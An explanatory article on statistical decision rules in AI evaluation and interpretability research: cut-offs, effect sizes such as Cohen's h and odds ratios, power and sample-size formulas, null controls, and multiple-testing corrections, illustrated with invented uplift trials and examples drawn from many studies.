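# How pass thresholds and effect-size cut-offs are set in AI evaluation and interpretability studies

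## What is a cut-off, and what does it decide?

A cut-off, or pass threshold, is the value that a result must reach before researchers declare a pass, a fail or a finding. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) relies on cut-offs because many of its questions call for a yes or a no, while its measurements are rates, scores and differences. For example, a developer may ask whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, or a researcher may ask whether some part of a neural network represents a given concept. Researchers have to choose which values count as a yes, so two teams with identical data can publish opposite verdicts if they choose different cut-offs.

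### Evaluations and interpretability studies

Evaluations measure what a model can do or help people do. Many are benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions and software scores the answers. Others are randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks from trials because a high benchmark score does not imply that a model's users will do better on real tasks.

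Lift is how much higher a rate or score is with some factor than without it. Uplift is the lift in what people with an AI model can do, compared with people without one. The guidelines' preferred term is "treatment effect", because "uplift" implies improvement, and access to a model may leave performance unchanged or reduce it.

Interpretability studies examine a model's internals. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property off the activations. They can also use ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how the output changes. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many directions. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and people often label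 it with a human-readable meaning based on the text that activates it most strongly. These methods all produce scores, and researchers need a standard for judging them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives as examples a probe's accuracy on test data and how faithfully a proposed circuit, a small part of the network, reproduces the behaviour under study.

### The parts of a decision rule

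A decision rule combines a quantity, a comparison, a number to reach and a consequence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes an example from experiments on small language models of the Pythia family. The researchers measure how often a given token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in the text when a feature is active, and compare this with the token's ordinary frequency. If the token is more than four times as frequent as usual, they accept that the feature and the token are associated.

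The choice of what to measure can matter more than the value of the cut-off. The same work examines a rule from physics under which a simplified description of a chaotic system passes if it predicts its own future with an error below 0.25. A deliberately empty description, which turns every state into zero and then always predicts zero, passed on 124 of 129 systems. Its error on those systems was exactly zero, so no stricter cut-off could have excluded it.

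Reaching a cut-off can be a good or a bad result, depending on the study. In a safety evaluation, it often means that the model has a dangerous capability, and the developer may then add safeguards or withhold the model. Some safety rules use two thresholds. Evaluators treat the capability as present if the result is above the rule-in threshold and as absent if it is below the rule-out threshold. A result between the two is inconclusive, and evaluators usually run more tests.

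### One trial, several effect sizes

Suppose researchers give 240 people a difficult planning task, randomly assigning 120 to work with a model and 120 to work without it. 48 people (40 percent) succeed with the model, compared with 30 (25 percent) without it.

An effect size is the magnitude of a difference. The uplift here is 15 percentage points in raw units, or 1.6 as a ratio (40 divided by 25). Both figures describe the same 78 successes, and a reader cannot tell from the word "uplift" alone which one an author means.

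Other effect sizes put results on a common scale. Cohen's d divides a difference between two averages by the spread (standard deviation) of the data. If the participants also received marks out of 100, with averages of 62 and 56 and a spread of 20, d would be 6/20, or 0.3. For success rates the counterpart is Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √0.40 − 2 arcsin √0.25 = 1.369 − 1.047 ≈ 0.32

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a gap of a given number of points is easier to distinguish from chance variation. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, treating an h of 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that operate computers leak private information, reports h alongside percentage-point differences. The gap between the best and worst models in the study has an h of 2.09, and the effect of the strongest defence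 against leaks has an h of 0.51.

An author could also report the odds ratio. The odds of success are 48 to 72 with the model and 30 to 90 without it, so the odds ratio is 2. An author could correctly report the same trial as a 1.6-fold rise in the success rate or a twofold rise in the odds.

The choice of measure can also change which of two studies looks more alarming. In another invented trial, with a much harder task, 2 percent of people succeed without the model and 6 percent succeed with it.

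| | Without model | With model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning task | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| Harder task | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.21 |

The model helps more with the harder task as measured by the ratio, but more with the planning task as measured by the difference. The measures disagree because of the baseline, the success rate without the model. When few people succeed unaided, a handful of extra successes produces a large ratio, whereas a high baseline limits how large the ratio can be. If 25 percent of people succeed without help, the ratio cannot exceed 4 even if everybody succeeds with the model, so this planning task could never count as worrying under a rule that requires a fivefold uplift.

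Medical statisticians have long known that how large an effect looks depends on the scale used to report it. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses data on a blood pressure treatment that multiplies the risk of a stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. The treatment lowers the number of strokes per 1,000 people from 15 to 9 in patients at mild risk, and from 200 to 120 in patients at moderate risk. Doctors would have to treat 167 patients at mild risk to prevent one stroke, but only 13 at moderate risk. The paper also cites experiments in which physicians' willingness to treat depended on the scale used to report the effect.

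A ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In the planning trial the success rate rises from 25 to 40 percent, a ratio of 1.6, while the failure rate falls from 75 to 60 percent, a ratio of 0.8, which sounds like a smaller change. The difference is 15 points either way. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, give invented figures in which an exposure raises a risk from 70 to 90 percent in men and from 20 to 30 percent in women. The risk ratio is higher for women (1.50 against 1.29). But if one counts the people who escape the harm, the ratio shows a stronger effect in men, whose share falls from 30 to 10 percent, than in women, whose share falls from 80 to 70 percent. When they drew the risks at random, the two ways of counting disagreed about which group the exposure affected more in one case out of six.

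### Real, large and specific effects

Researchers often use a single cut-off to decide whether an effect is real, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether it is specific to the thing claimed. A result can meet any one of these conditions and fail the others.

Testing whether an effect is real means asking how easily chance could have produced the result. Even if the model made no difference, the two groups in the planning trial would usually differ somewhat. A gap of at least 15 points, in either direction, would occur in about 13 of every 1,000 such trials. That proportion, about 0.013, is the p-value. It does not measure how big the effect is. It is also not the probability that the model has no effect, as Patra and Jha (2026) point out in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice.

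Whether a gap between two models could be noise depends strongly on sample size. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats benchmark questions as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions and compares two fictional models. One leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.2 to 3.8 points. The other leads by 3.1 points on a coding test of 164 questions, but this larger gap could easily be noise because its interval runs from a deficit of 1.0 points to a lead of 7.2.

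Judging whether an effect is large enough requires a standard from outside the data. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest effect that would matter for the decision. Patra and Jha give the example of a school district that is considering buying a reading app and decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. They then construct two trials with the same p-value, 0.034. The gain is 0.30 standard deviations in the trial with 100 pupils per group and 0.03 in the trial with 10,000 per group. Both results pass the usual test against zero (a p-value below 0.05), but the second gain is clearly too small to be worth the money.

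The opposite mistake is to read a weak result as proof that there is no effect. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much AI graders change their verdicts when the wording of the prompt changes. It treats differences below 0.02 on its score as too small to matter in practice. But many of its individual comparisons could not have detected an effect as small as the one they found, and a small estimate from such a comparison is poor evidence that the true effect is small. In the planning trial, the 95 percent interval for the uplift runs from about 3 to 27 points, so the evidence that the model helps is much stronger than the evidence about how much it helps.

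Specificity concerns what explains the effect. Suppose the researchers add a third group of 120 people who use an ordinary search engine, and 42 of them (35 percent) succeed. The control-relative difference is a result minus the result of the same procedure on a control. For the model, it is 15 points against people with no tool but only 5 points against people with a search engine. The 15-point difference may still be real and large enough to matter, but most of it seems to come from access to information, which a search engine also provides. A claim about what the model itself adds would have to rest on the 5-point difference, which could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

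The Pythia experiments show the same thing inside a network. The fourfold rule for features rejected all 16 meaningless candidates that the researchers built to test it. The researchers then ablated features strongly associated with a token to see whether each one mattered more for predicting that token than for predicting the rest of the text. This was true of 45 percent of the 405 features compared, against 0.5 percent of control features with similar activity but other associations. The rule had picked out features with real information about their tokens, but for more than half of them it had not established the specific role that a name such as "the feature for this token" suggests. The ablation test may have missed some genuine cases, since in two of the four model layers the researchers could not confirm that it worked.

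Those meaningless candidates are null controls, cases built to lack the property under test, which a sound test should reject. A positive control is a case known to have the property, which a sound test should accept. In the planning trial, a null control could be a group whose "model" gives fluent advice about an unrelated task, and a positive control could be a group with an expert tutor. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a machine-learning system for analysing genetic sequences, uses both kinds of control by repeating its analysis on randomly shuffled labels, where it should find nothing, and on simulated labels that depend on five known features, which it should recover. Without a positive control, it is hard to tell whether an empty result means that the effect is absent or that the instrument is broken. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson,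 2026) documents measurements that failed and still returned a plausible number.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a pass where there is no effect, and a false negative is a failure to detect an effect that exists. If the planning task stands for something dangerous, a false positive means that evaluators label a harmless model dangerous, and a false negative means that they miss a dangerous one. In interpretability, a false positive means that researchers assign a feature a meaning it does not have.

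Moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common. The table shows this for the planning trial, with 120 people in each group and a baseline of 25 percent. The evaluators declare an uplift when the observed difference reaches the cut-off.

| Cut-off | False positives, if the model has no effect | False negatives, if the true uplift is 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 21% | 4% |
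| 10 points | 4% | 18% |
| 15 points | 0.5% | 47% |

As the bottom row shows, evaluators who set the cut-off at 15 points because they care about an uplift of that size would miss a true 15-point uplift almost half the time. Chance pushes the observed figure below the true one about as often as above it. A larger trial can reduce both false positives and false negatives. With 480 people in each group and a cut-off of 10 points, false positives fall below 0.1 percent and false negatives to about 4 percent.

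The significance level, or alpha, is the rate of false positives that a test allows when there is no effect. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. With the cut-off at 10 points, the planning trial has an alpha of about 4 percent and a power of 82 percent for a true uplift of 15 points. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80 percent. For this trial, it is about 17 points under the conventional two-sided test with an alpha of 5 percent. This is different from the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest change that would alter the evaluators' decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises evaluators to plan a study around the smallest effect of interest and to write it down before the results arrive.

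### Where the number can come from

Researchers have several ways to arrive at a cut-off:

- A power analysis relates the size of a study to the smallest effect that it could reliably detect.
- A target rate of false positives fixes how often the researchers will accept a mistaken finding, as in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which aims for no more than 10 percent false discoveries among the features it accepts.
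- A control supplies a score to beat, for instance the score that the same method reaches on a network with random weights.
- A model of harm estimates how much additional damage a given amount of help would cause.
- A human baseline takes the performance of novices or experts as the mark.
- Convention supplies a familiar or convenient figure, such as the 0.02 in *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of checks on benchmarks, which describes its thresholds as "engineering choices, not statistical thresholds".
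- A rule built from past failures sets the bar where it would have stopped an earlier mistake.

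## Can a power analysis say where the cut-off should be?

A power analysis links the significance level, the power, the sample size and the size of the true effect, so that any three determine the fourth. By convention, researchers usually set the significance level at 5 percent and the power at 80 percent. They then either choose an effect size and calculate how many cases they need, or take the number of cases they can collect and calculate the minimum detectable effect. The result describes what a study can detect, but it cannot show that an effect of that size matters, because the calculation does not include the effect's consequences.

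Researchers sometimes treat the smallest gap a study can detect as the smallest gap that matters. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) studies saved readings of documents that a language model can reuse across requests. It describes updated readings as "within a workable distance" of freshly built ones because the gap in accuracy was within ten points, the smallest gap that the available documents could reveal. With more documents, the study could have detected a smaller gap, and the same reasoning would have led to a stricter cut-off even though users' needs had not changed.

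### The formula for two groups

The planning trial had 120 people in each group, and 25 percent of people succeeded without the model. If the researchers repeated the trial many times, the observed difference would vary by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For n people per group and a success rate near p in both groups, it is

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/120) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points

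A two-sided test at the 5 percent level declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 11.0 points here. Now suppose that the model has a true uplift of δ. The observed differences then form a bell curve centred on δ, and 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80 percent of trials to clear 11.0 points, δ therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors higher than that:

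δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × 5.59 ≈ 15.7 points

Success rates closer to 50 percent vary more, so the short formula underestimates the spread in the group with the model. The figure of about 17 points in the previous section comes from a fuller calculation that accounts for this.

Solving for the sample size gives

n = 2.80² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A trial would need about 1,180 people per group to reliably detect an uplift of 5 points, and few human uplift trials could recruit that many.

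The minimum detectable effect also depends on the two conventions. The table gives it in points for the planning trial, using the short formula.

| Significance level | 50% power | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.0 | 15.7 | 18.1 |
| 1% | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.6 |

All six figures are for the same 240 people. A developer who used the minimum detectable effect as the cut-off for danger could move the cut-off without changing how much harm the model could do. Choosing stricter conventions could almost double it, and recruiting four times as many people would halve it.

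The effect size in the formula has to come from outside the power analysis, ideally from the smallest effect of interest. If an uplift of 5 points would be dangerous and the evaluators can include only 120 people per group, the trial is too small to detect that uplift reliably. An experiment can also be larger than necessary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against sizing an experiment to detect a gain too small to justify switching to a more expensive system, since the result could not affect the decision.

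### Why an observed 15 points can still be significant

The planning trial found an uplift of 15 points with a p-value of 0.013, even though 15 points is below the minimum detectable effect. This is possible because the minimum detectable effect is a true effect, used before the trial to work out how often the trial would detect it. The significance test applies to the observed difference, which only has to exceed about 11 or 12 points. Dismissing the 15 points as "below the detection limit" would in effect raise the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.80, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.5 percent.

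Low power is a reason to be cautious about the size of a significant result. Suppose the true uplift is 5 points and a trial must show an uplift of at least 11 points to reach significance. About one trial in seven would do so, and the estimate from each would be more than double the true uplift. If researchers publish only their significant results, readers will see only these exaggerated estimates.

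### Two models, one set of questions

Most AI evaluations compare models rather than groups of people, and the models usually answer the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the variation. Miller gives the number of questions needed for such a paired comparison:

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>)/δ²

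The first bracket is the same 1.96 + 0.84 as before, and δ is the true difference in average score between models A and B. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. The terms σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² measure how much each model's score varies across repeated answers to the same question, and K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>B</sub> are how many answers each model gives per question.

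In Miller's worked example, the evaluators want to detect a difference of 3 points, ω² is 1/9 and repeated answers do not vary. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. The 1/9 is a slip, because Miller's assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 questions. A correlation of one third would give 1/9. The requirement is quite sensitive to an input that evaluators have to guess or, as Miller recommends, estimate from earlier results.

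Asking each question several times helps up to a point. For 198 questions whose answers vary between attempts, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even an unlimited number of answers would leave it at about 6.6 points, because repetition doesn't reduce ω².

The formula also treats the questions as independent, although Miller provides a version for related questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the effect of this assumption on a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each question from a template. The score's standard deviation between draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from only 10 templates. Counting 100 problems in both cases would badly overstate the power of the second test.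 Evaluators can allow for this in advance. Qiu used pilot data on 15 other questions to predict that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two code repositories are about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are less reliable for small benchmarks because they come from the normal distribution, which describes averages well only when the sample is large enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the standard 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. The interval also shrinks to zero width when a model answers every question correctly, as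 if its accuracy were certain. Comparisons of two models on the same questions have the same weakness. They recommend Bayesian intervals or, for a single model, the Wilson interval, which runs from 84 to 100 percent for 20 correct answers out of 20.

Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but deliberately give no exact number above which it becomes safe. Their warning therefore matters little for an evaluation of the size Miller recommends, but a lot for specialised benchmarks with a few dozen questions. On those, a test with a nominal 5 percent false positive rate may exceed that rate, and a power calculation based on the same approximation may also be inaccurate.

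Researchers can avoid the approximation by simulating the study. They generate many artificial datasets with a chosen true effect, run the planned test on each, and count how often the result is significant. A simulation would also reveal a criterion that no data could satisfy, such as requiring p below 0.05 from a two-sided sign test on five pairs, where the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625.

### How many studies are too small?

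Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, popularised this simulation method in language-processing research. They used it to test whether standard benchmarks could support the claims researchers based on them. They estimated the minimum detectable gain in accuracy over the best system of the time and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record. The table shows these gains in percentage points for some of the test sets.

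| Test set | Questions | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest sets, the typical claimed gain was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 percent of all the comparisons had adequate power. They suggested enlarging or retiring the test sets that had become too small. In machine translation, they found that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75 percent power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

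They also advise against calculating a study's power from the effect observed in that study, because this only restates the p-value. A result that just reaches significance always appears to have had about 50 percent power. They based their own estimates for past papers on trends across the other papers.

Those benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, but a newer survey found a similar problem in evaluations where a language model grades the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and recovered 60 published improvements, with a median of 0.28 points. The minimum detectable differences on four sets of questions ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench, a popular set of conversation tasks, were below the detectable difference. Only 46 to 67 percent of the papers reported any uncertainty, depending on how the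 coders classified them.

Anand's limits equal 1.96 standard errors of the difference, which gives a power of only about 50 percent. Using the usual 80 percent would raise the limits to between 0.59 and 1.77 points. However, the panel of nine grading models included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and their disagreements with the others probably made the limits higher than they would be with a well-chosen panel.

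Anand also found that adding questions cannot fully make up for having only one grader, because graders favour different systems and a single grader's preference cannot be averaged out. Even with unlimited questions, the smallest difference a study with one grader could detect was between 0.40 and 1.09 points. A standard power analysis that counts only questions would make such a study look more sensitive than it is.

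An improvement smaller than the detectable difference may still be real. The survey shows that the individual comparisons were weak evidence, but it doesn't show which improvements would hold up in a larger test. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) offers a software library, sk-power, for making these estimates before an evaluation.

### Requiring the estimate to exceed a floor

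Many studies require an effect to be large as well as significant. A common rule is that the estimate must exceed a floor, such as 15 points, and researchers often set the floor at the smallest effect of interest. A true effect exactly at the floor then passes only about half the time, as the planning trial showed, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the floor as above it.

If the true effect equals the floor, a larger sample pulls the estimates closer to it, but half of them still fall below. For an estimate to pass 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to exceed the floor by 0.84 standard errors. A larger sample narrows that margin but cannot eliminate it.

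The table compares three rules for the planning trial when the smallest effect of interest is 15 points. The figures allow for the larger spread in the group with the model.

| Rule for declaring an uplift | Pass rate at a true 15 points, 120 per group | Pass rate at a true 15 points, 480 per group | True uplift needed for an 80% pass rate, 120 per group | True uplift needed for an 80% pass rate, 480 per group |
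|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly different from zero | 70% | over 99% | 17 points | 8 points |
| Estimate above 15 points | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 18 points |
| Whole 95% interval above 15 points | 2.5% | 2.5% | 32 points | 23 points |

A test against zero in the larger trial will detect almost every uplift of 15 points, but it will also flag many uplifts too small to matter. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 15 points gives strong evidence that the uplift is large enough, but it will miss many uplifts that are. Power analysis can supply all the numbers in the table, but the choice between the rules depends on which mistake is worse.

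*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows the effect of a floor in a published protocol. It asked whether two models with similar average toxicity, and similar toxicity in their worst tenth of outputs, could still differ in tail index, which describes how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. A pair of models would pass if the 95 percent intervals for their indices did not overlap and the estimated difference exceeded a floor of 0.10.

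Zhou chose the sample size with a power formula for an ordinary test against zero. For a true difference of 0.10, the formula gives 2 × 2.80²/0.10², or about 1,570 extreme scores per model, roughly the top 5 percent of scores from 30,000 prompts. But the actual pass rule was stricter than that test. In simulations with a true difference of 0.10, the pass rate levelled off at about 46 percent, however large the sample. At the planned sample size, the pass rate reached 80 percent only as the true difference approached 0.15. The pass rate was less than 10 percent for a true difference of 0.05 and at most 4 percent when there was no difference.

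Zhou regards the low pass rate at the floor as intended caution. That is reasonable if a difference should clearly exceed 0.10 before anyone publishes it. But if 0.10 is the smallest difference that would matter, the rule misses more than half of the differences of that size. Zhou advises planning for a true effect about 1.5 times the floor. This tells researchers what they can expect to find, but the rule still misses most effects at the floor.

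The same study shows why the sample size was worth calculating. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28, nearly three times the floor. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

### Deciding whether to run a study

Researchers can also use power analysis to cancel a study that is unlikely to settle anything. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, adopted such a rule in an audit of a robot-control system that predicts future camera images along with its actions. They wanted to know whether two ways of saving computation affected each other when combined. From a small preliminary sample, they estimated the standard deviation s of the paired differences and projected the half-width of the 95 percent interval for a full run with N cases:

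h = 1.96 × s/√N

They would launch the full run only if h was smaller than the separation between the outcomes they had agreed in advance to distinguish. The preliminary sample of 16 cases failed this check, with an estimated effect of 0.0045 and average noise per case of 0.0066. They did not launch the full run, and they reported the question as inconclusive rather than reporting no effect.

This rule is weaker than the usual standard of 80 percent power. If h just meets the rule, a true effect equal to the separation lies 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the study would detect it only about half the time. The rule therefore excludes only runs with less than about 50 percent power. For 80 percent power, h has to be below 70 percent of the separation (1.96 divided by 2.80).

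A preliminary sample of 16 is also too small for a reliable projection. Even with normally distributed data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be about 25 percent lower or 55 percent higher than the estimate. If it were 55 percent higher, the full run would need 2.4 times as many cases as planned. Researchers still have to choose the separation by judging which outcomes are worth telling apart.

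### When is a null result informative?

A null result is evidence against an effect of a given size only if the study had a good chance of detecting it. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, which used three AI graders from one company, rewording the prompts appeared to make no meaningful difference to factuality grades. The later version estimates the effect at 0.057, almost three times the study's threshold for practical importance.

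A study's planned power may not apply to the comparison that decides its result. Only one pair of models in Zhou's study was similar enough to compare, and their tail indices differed by 0.095. Zhou rejects the hypothesis but reads the result as a failure to detect an effect above the floor, not as proof that there is none. This caution is justified because the final comparison had less power than planned. It used the top 1 percent of scores, or about 300 per model, instead of the top 5 percent. With 300 scores, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 0.23. Combining the two models' intervals gives a range for the difference of roughly −0.06 to 0.25, which includes both zero and values well above the floor.

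A claim that two systems perform equally well needs its own test and sample size. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined claims that models compressed to run more cheaply perform as well as the originals. To support such a claim, researchers have to choose a margin m and show that the difference lies between −m and +m, usually by checking that the whole 90 percent interval does. If d is the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, and the models truly have equal accuracy, a test with 80 percent power needs

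n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/m²

The value 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the interval can extend past the margin on either side.

In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of a model scored 74.3 and 73.7 percent on 1,000 questions, but on 17.7 percent of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. A margin of 2 points would require about 3,780 questions, and a margin of 1 point four times as many. Singh gives 2,730 for the 2-point margin, but that figure uses 0.84 as the normal quantile for power and corresponds to a power of only about 60 percent. None of the 16 published claims Singh audited came with a margin stated in advance, so readers could not check whether the tests were large enough.

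The value of a clean result on a safety test depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of giving none in a test of 299 prompts. AdvBench, a common safety benchmark, has 520 prompts, well above that number. But a model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000 would still have about a 59 percent chance of passing all 520.

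Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent power would require about 4,700 prompts per model, by the two-group formula. Putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate takes far fewer. If the prompts are independent and representative of real use, 520 answers with no harmful ones among them rule out a rate above about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. Whether 0.6 percent is acceptable depends on what the harmful answers would lead to.

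## How is a cut-off derived from a target rate of false positives?

Researchers can choose the rate of false positives they will tolerate and then calculate the cut-off that produces it:

1. They choose a tolerable rate, such as 5 percent.
2. They collect or simulate scores from cases that lack the property under test. These scores form the null distribution.
3. They put the cut-off at the score that only 5 percent of those cases exceed.

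*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to detectors that recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, from a language model's internal signals. With 200 harmless prompts and a target of 5 percent, the cut-off is the score that 10 of them exceed.

In the planning trial, the null distribution comes from theory. If the model made no difference, the observed gaps would form a bell curve around zero with a standard error of 5.6 points. Five percent of that curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so evaluators who count only gaps in the model's favour would declare an uplift if the gap exceeded about 9 points. A target false-positive rate of 1 percent would raise the cut-off to about 13 points. A result that passes the 5 percent cut-off has a p-value below 0.05. When the null distribution can't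 be derived from theory, researchers can often estimate it by shuffling the labels many times and recording the score each time.

### How many null cases does a cut-off need?

A strict target requires many null cases. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) shows that the lowest target that n cases can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), which was 1.2 percent with 82 programming tasks. A 5 percent target needs at least 19 cases, and a 1 percent target needs at least 99. But the guarantee is an average over the samples that researchers might have drawn, so the cut-off from any one sample may have a false positive rate above the target.

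Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks for 95 percent confidence that the true rate is within the target. The strictest cut-off that a sample can supply is its highest null score. If 5 percent of all null cases lay above some score, the chance that m independent cases would all fall below it is 0.95<sup>m</sup>. This chance drops under 5 percent when

m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95, or 59 cases

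A target of 1 percent requires 299 cases, the same number as in Kaur's calculation for red-team tests. One of Gao's experiments with monitors for AI agents had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10 percent target. Gao set no cut-off and did not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

### Why 5 percent?

The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 5 percent level in his 1925 handbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, where he called it convenient to treat a deviation as significant if chance would produce one that large only once in 20 trials. On a bell curve, this cut-off is very close to two standard deviations. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson instead treated the level as a long-run error rate that investigators should set by weighing false positives against false negatives. Fisher later rejected the idea that scientists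 should use one fixed level in all circumstances. Patra and Jha note that researchers often conflate Fisher's approach with Neyman and Pearson's.

In 2018, 72 researchers led by Daniel Benjamin proposed lowering the default significance level for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They argued that a result just under 0.05 is weak evidence, especially in fields where most tested hypotheses are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80 percent power. At a level of 0.05, they will find 80 true effects and declare another 45 that do not exist, so 36 percent of their findings will be false. At 0.005, only four or five findings will be false. If the samples stay the same size, power falls to 50 percent, and about 8 percent of the findings will be false. Keeping power at 80 percent would require samples about 70 percent larger.

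Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied in the same year that no single level suits every study and that researchers should justify their alpha case by case. A level of 0.005 may be too strict for a first screening whose hits will all be tested again, and too lenient for a surprising claim that others will build on. Choosing alpha case by case is closer to what Neyman and Pearson had in mind. It is also harder, because the right level depends on how serious each kind of error is and on how many of the hypotheses are true. Interpretability researchers seldom know what share of their candidate features are real.

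### Testing thousands of features at once

Alpha applies to each test separately. If researchers test 10,000 features at the 0.05 level and none is related to the task, about 500 will pass. Testing the same data repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, checking a two-group study 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6 percent of studies.

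The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. With 10,000 features and an alpha of 0.05, each feature needs a p-value below 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false pass at or below 5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × q/m, where q is the target rate. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that one and all the smaller ones.

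The table shows the six smallest p-values from an invented set of ten tests, with both targets at 5 percent. The other four p-values are above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

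Six results pass without a correction, two with Bonferroni and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the third result's p-value exceeds its own limit, but the result still passes because it ranks ahead of the fifth, which meets its limit.

The gap between the methods matters more in a large search. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 features are real and that an uncorrected test would detect each of them with 80 percent power. On average, the three rules would give these results:

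| Rule | Real features found, out of 100 | False passes, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | 80 | 495 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% target | 18 | 2 |
| Bonferroni, 5% target | 4 | 0.05 |

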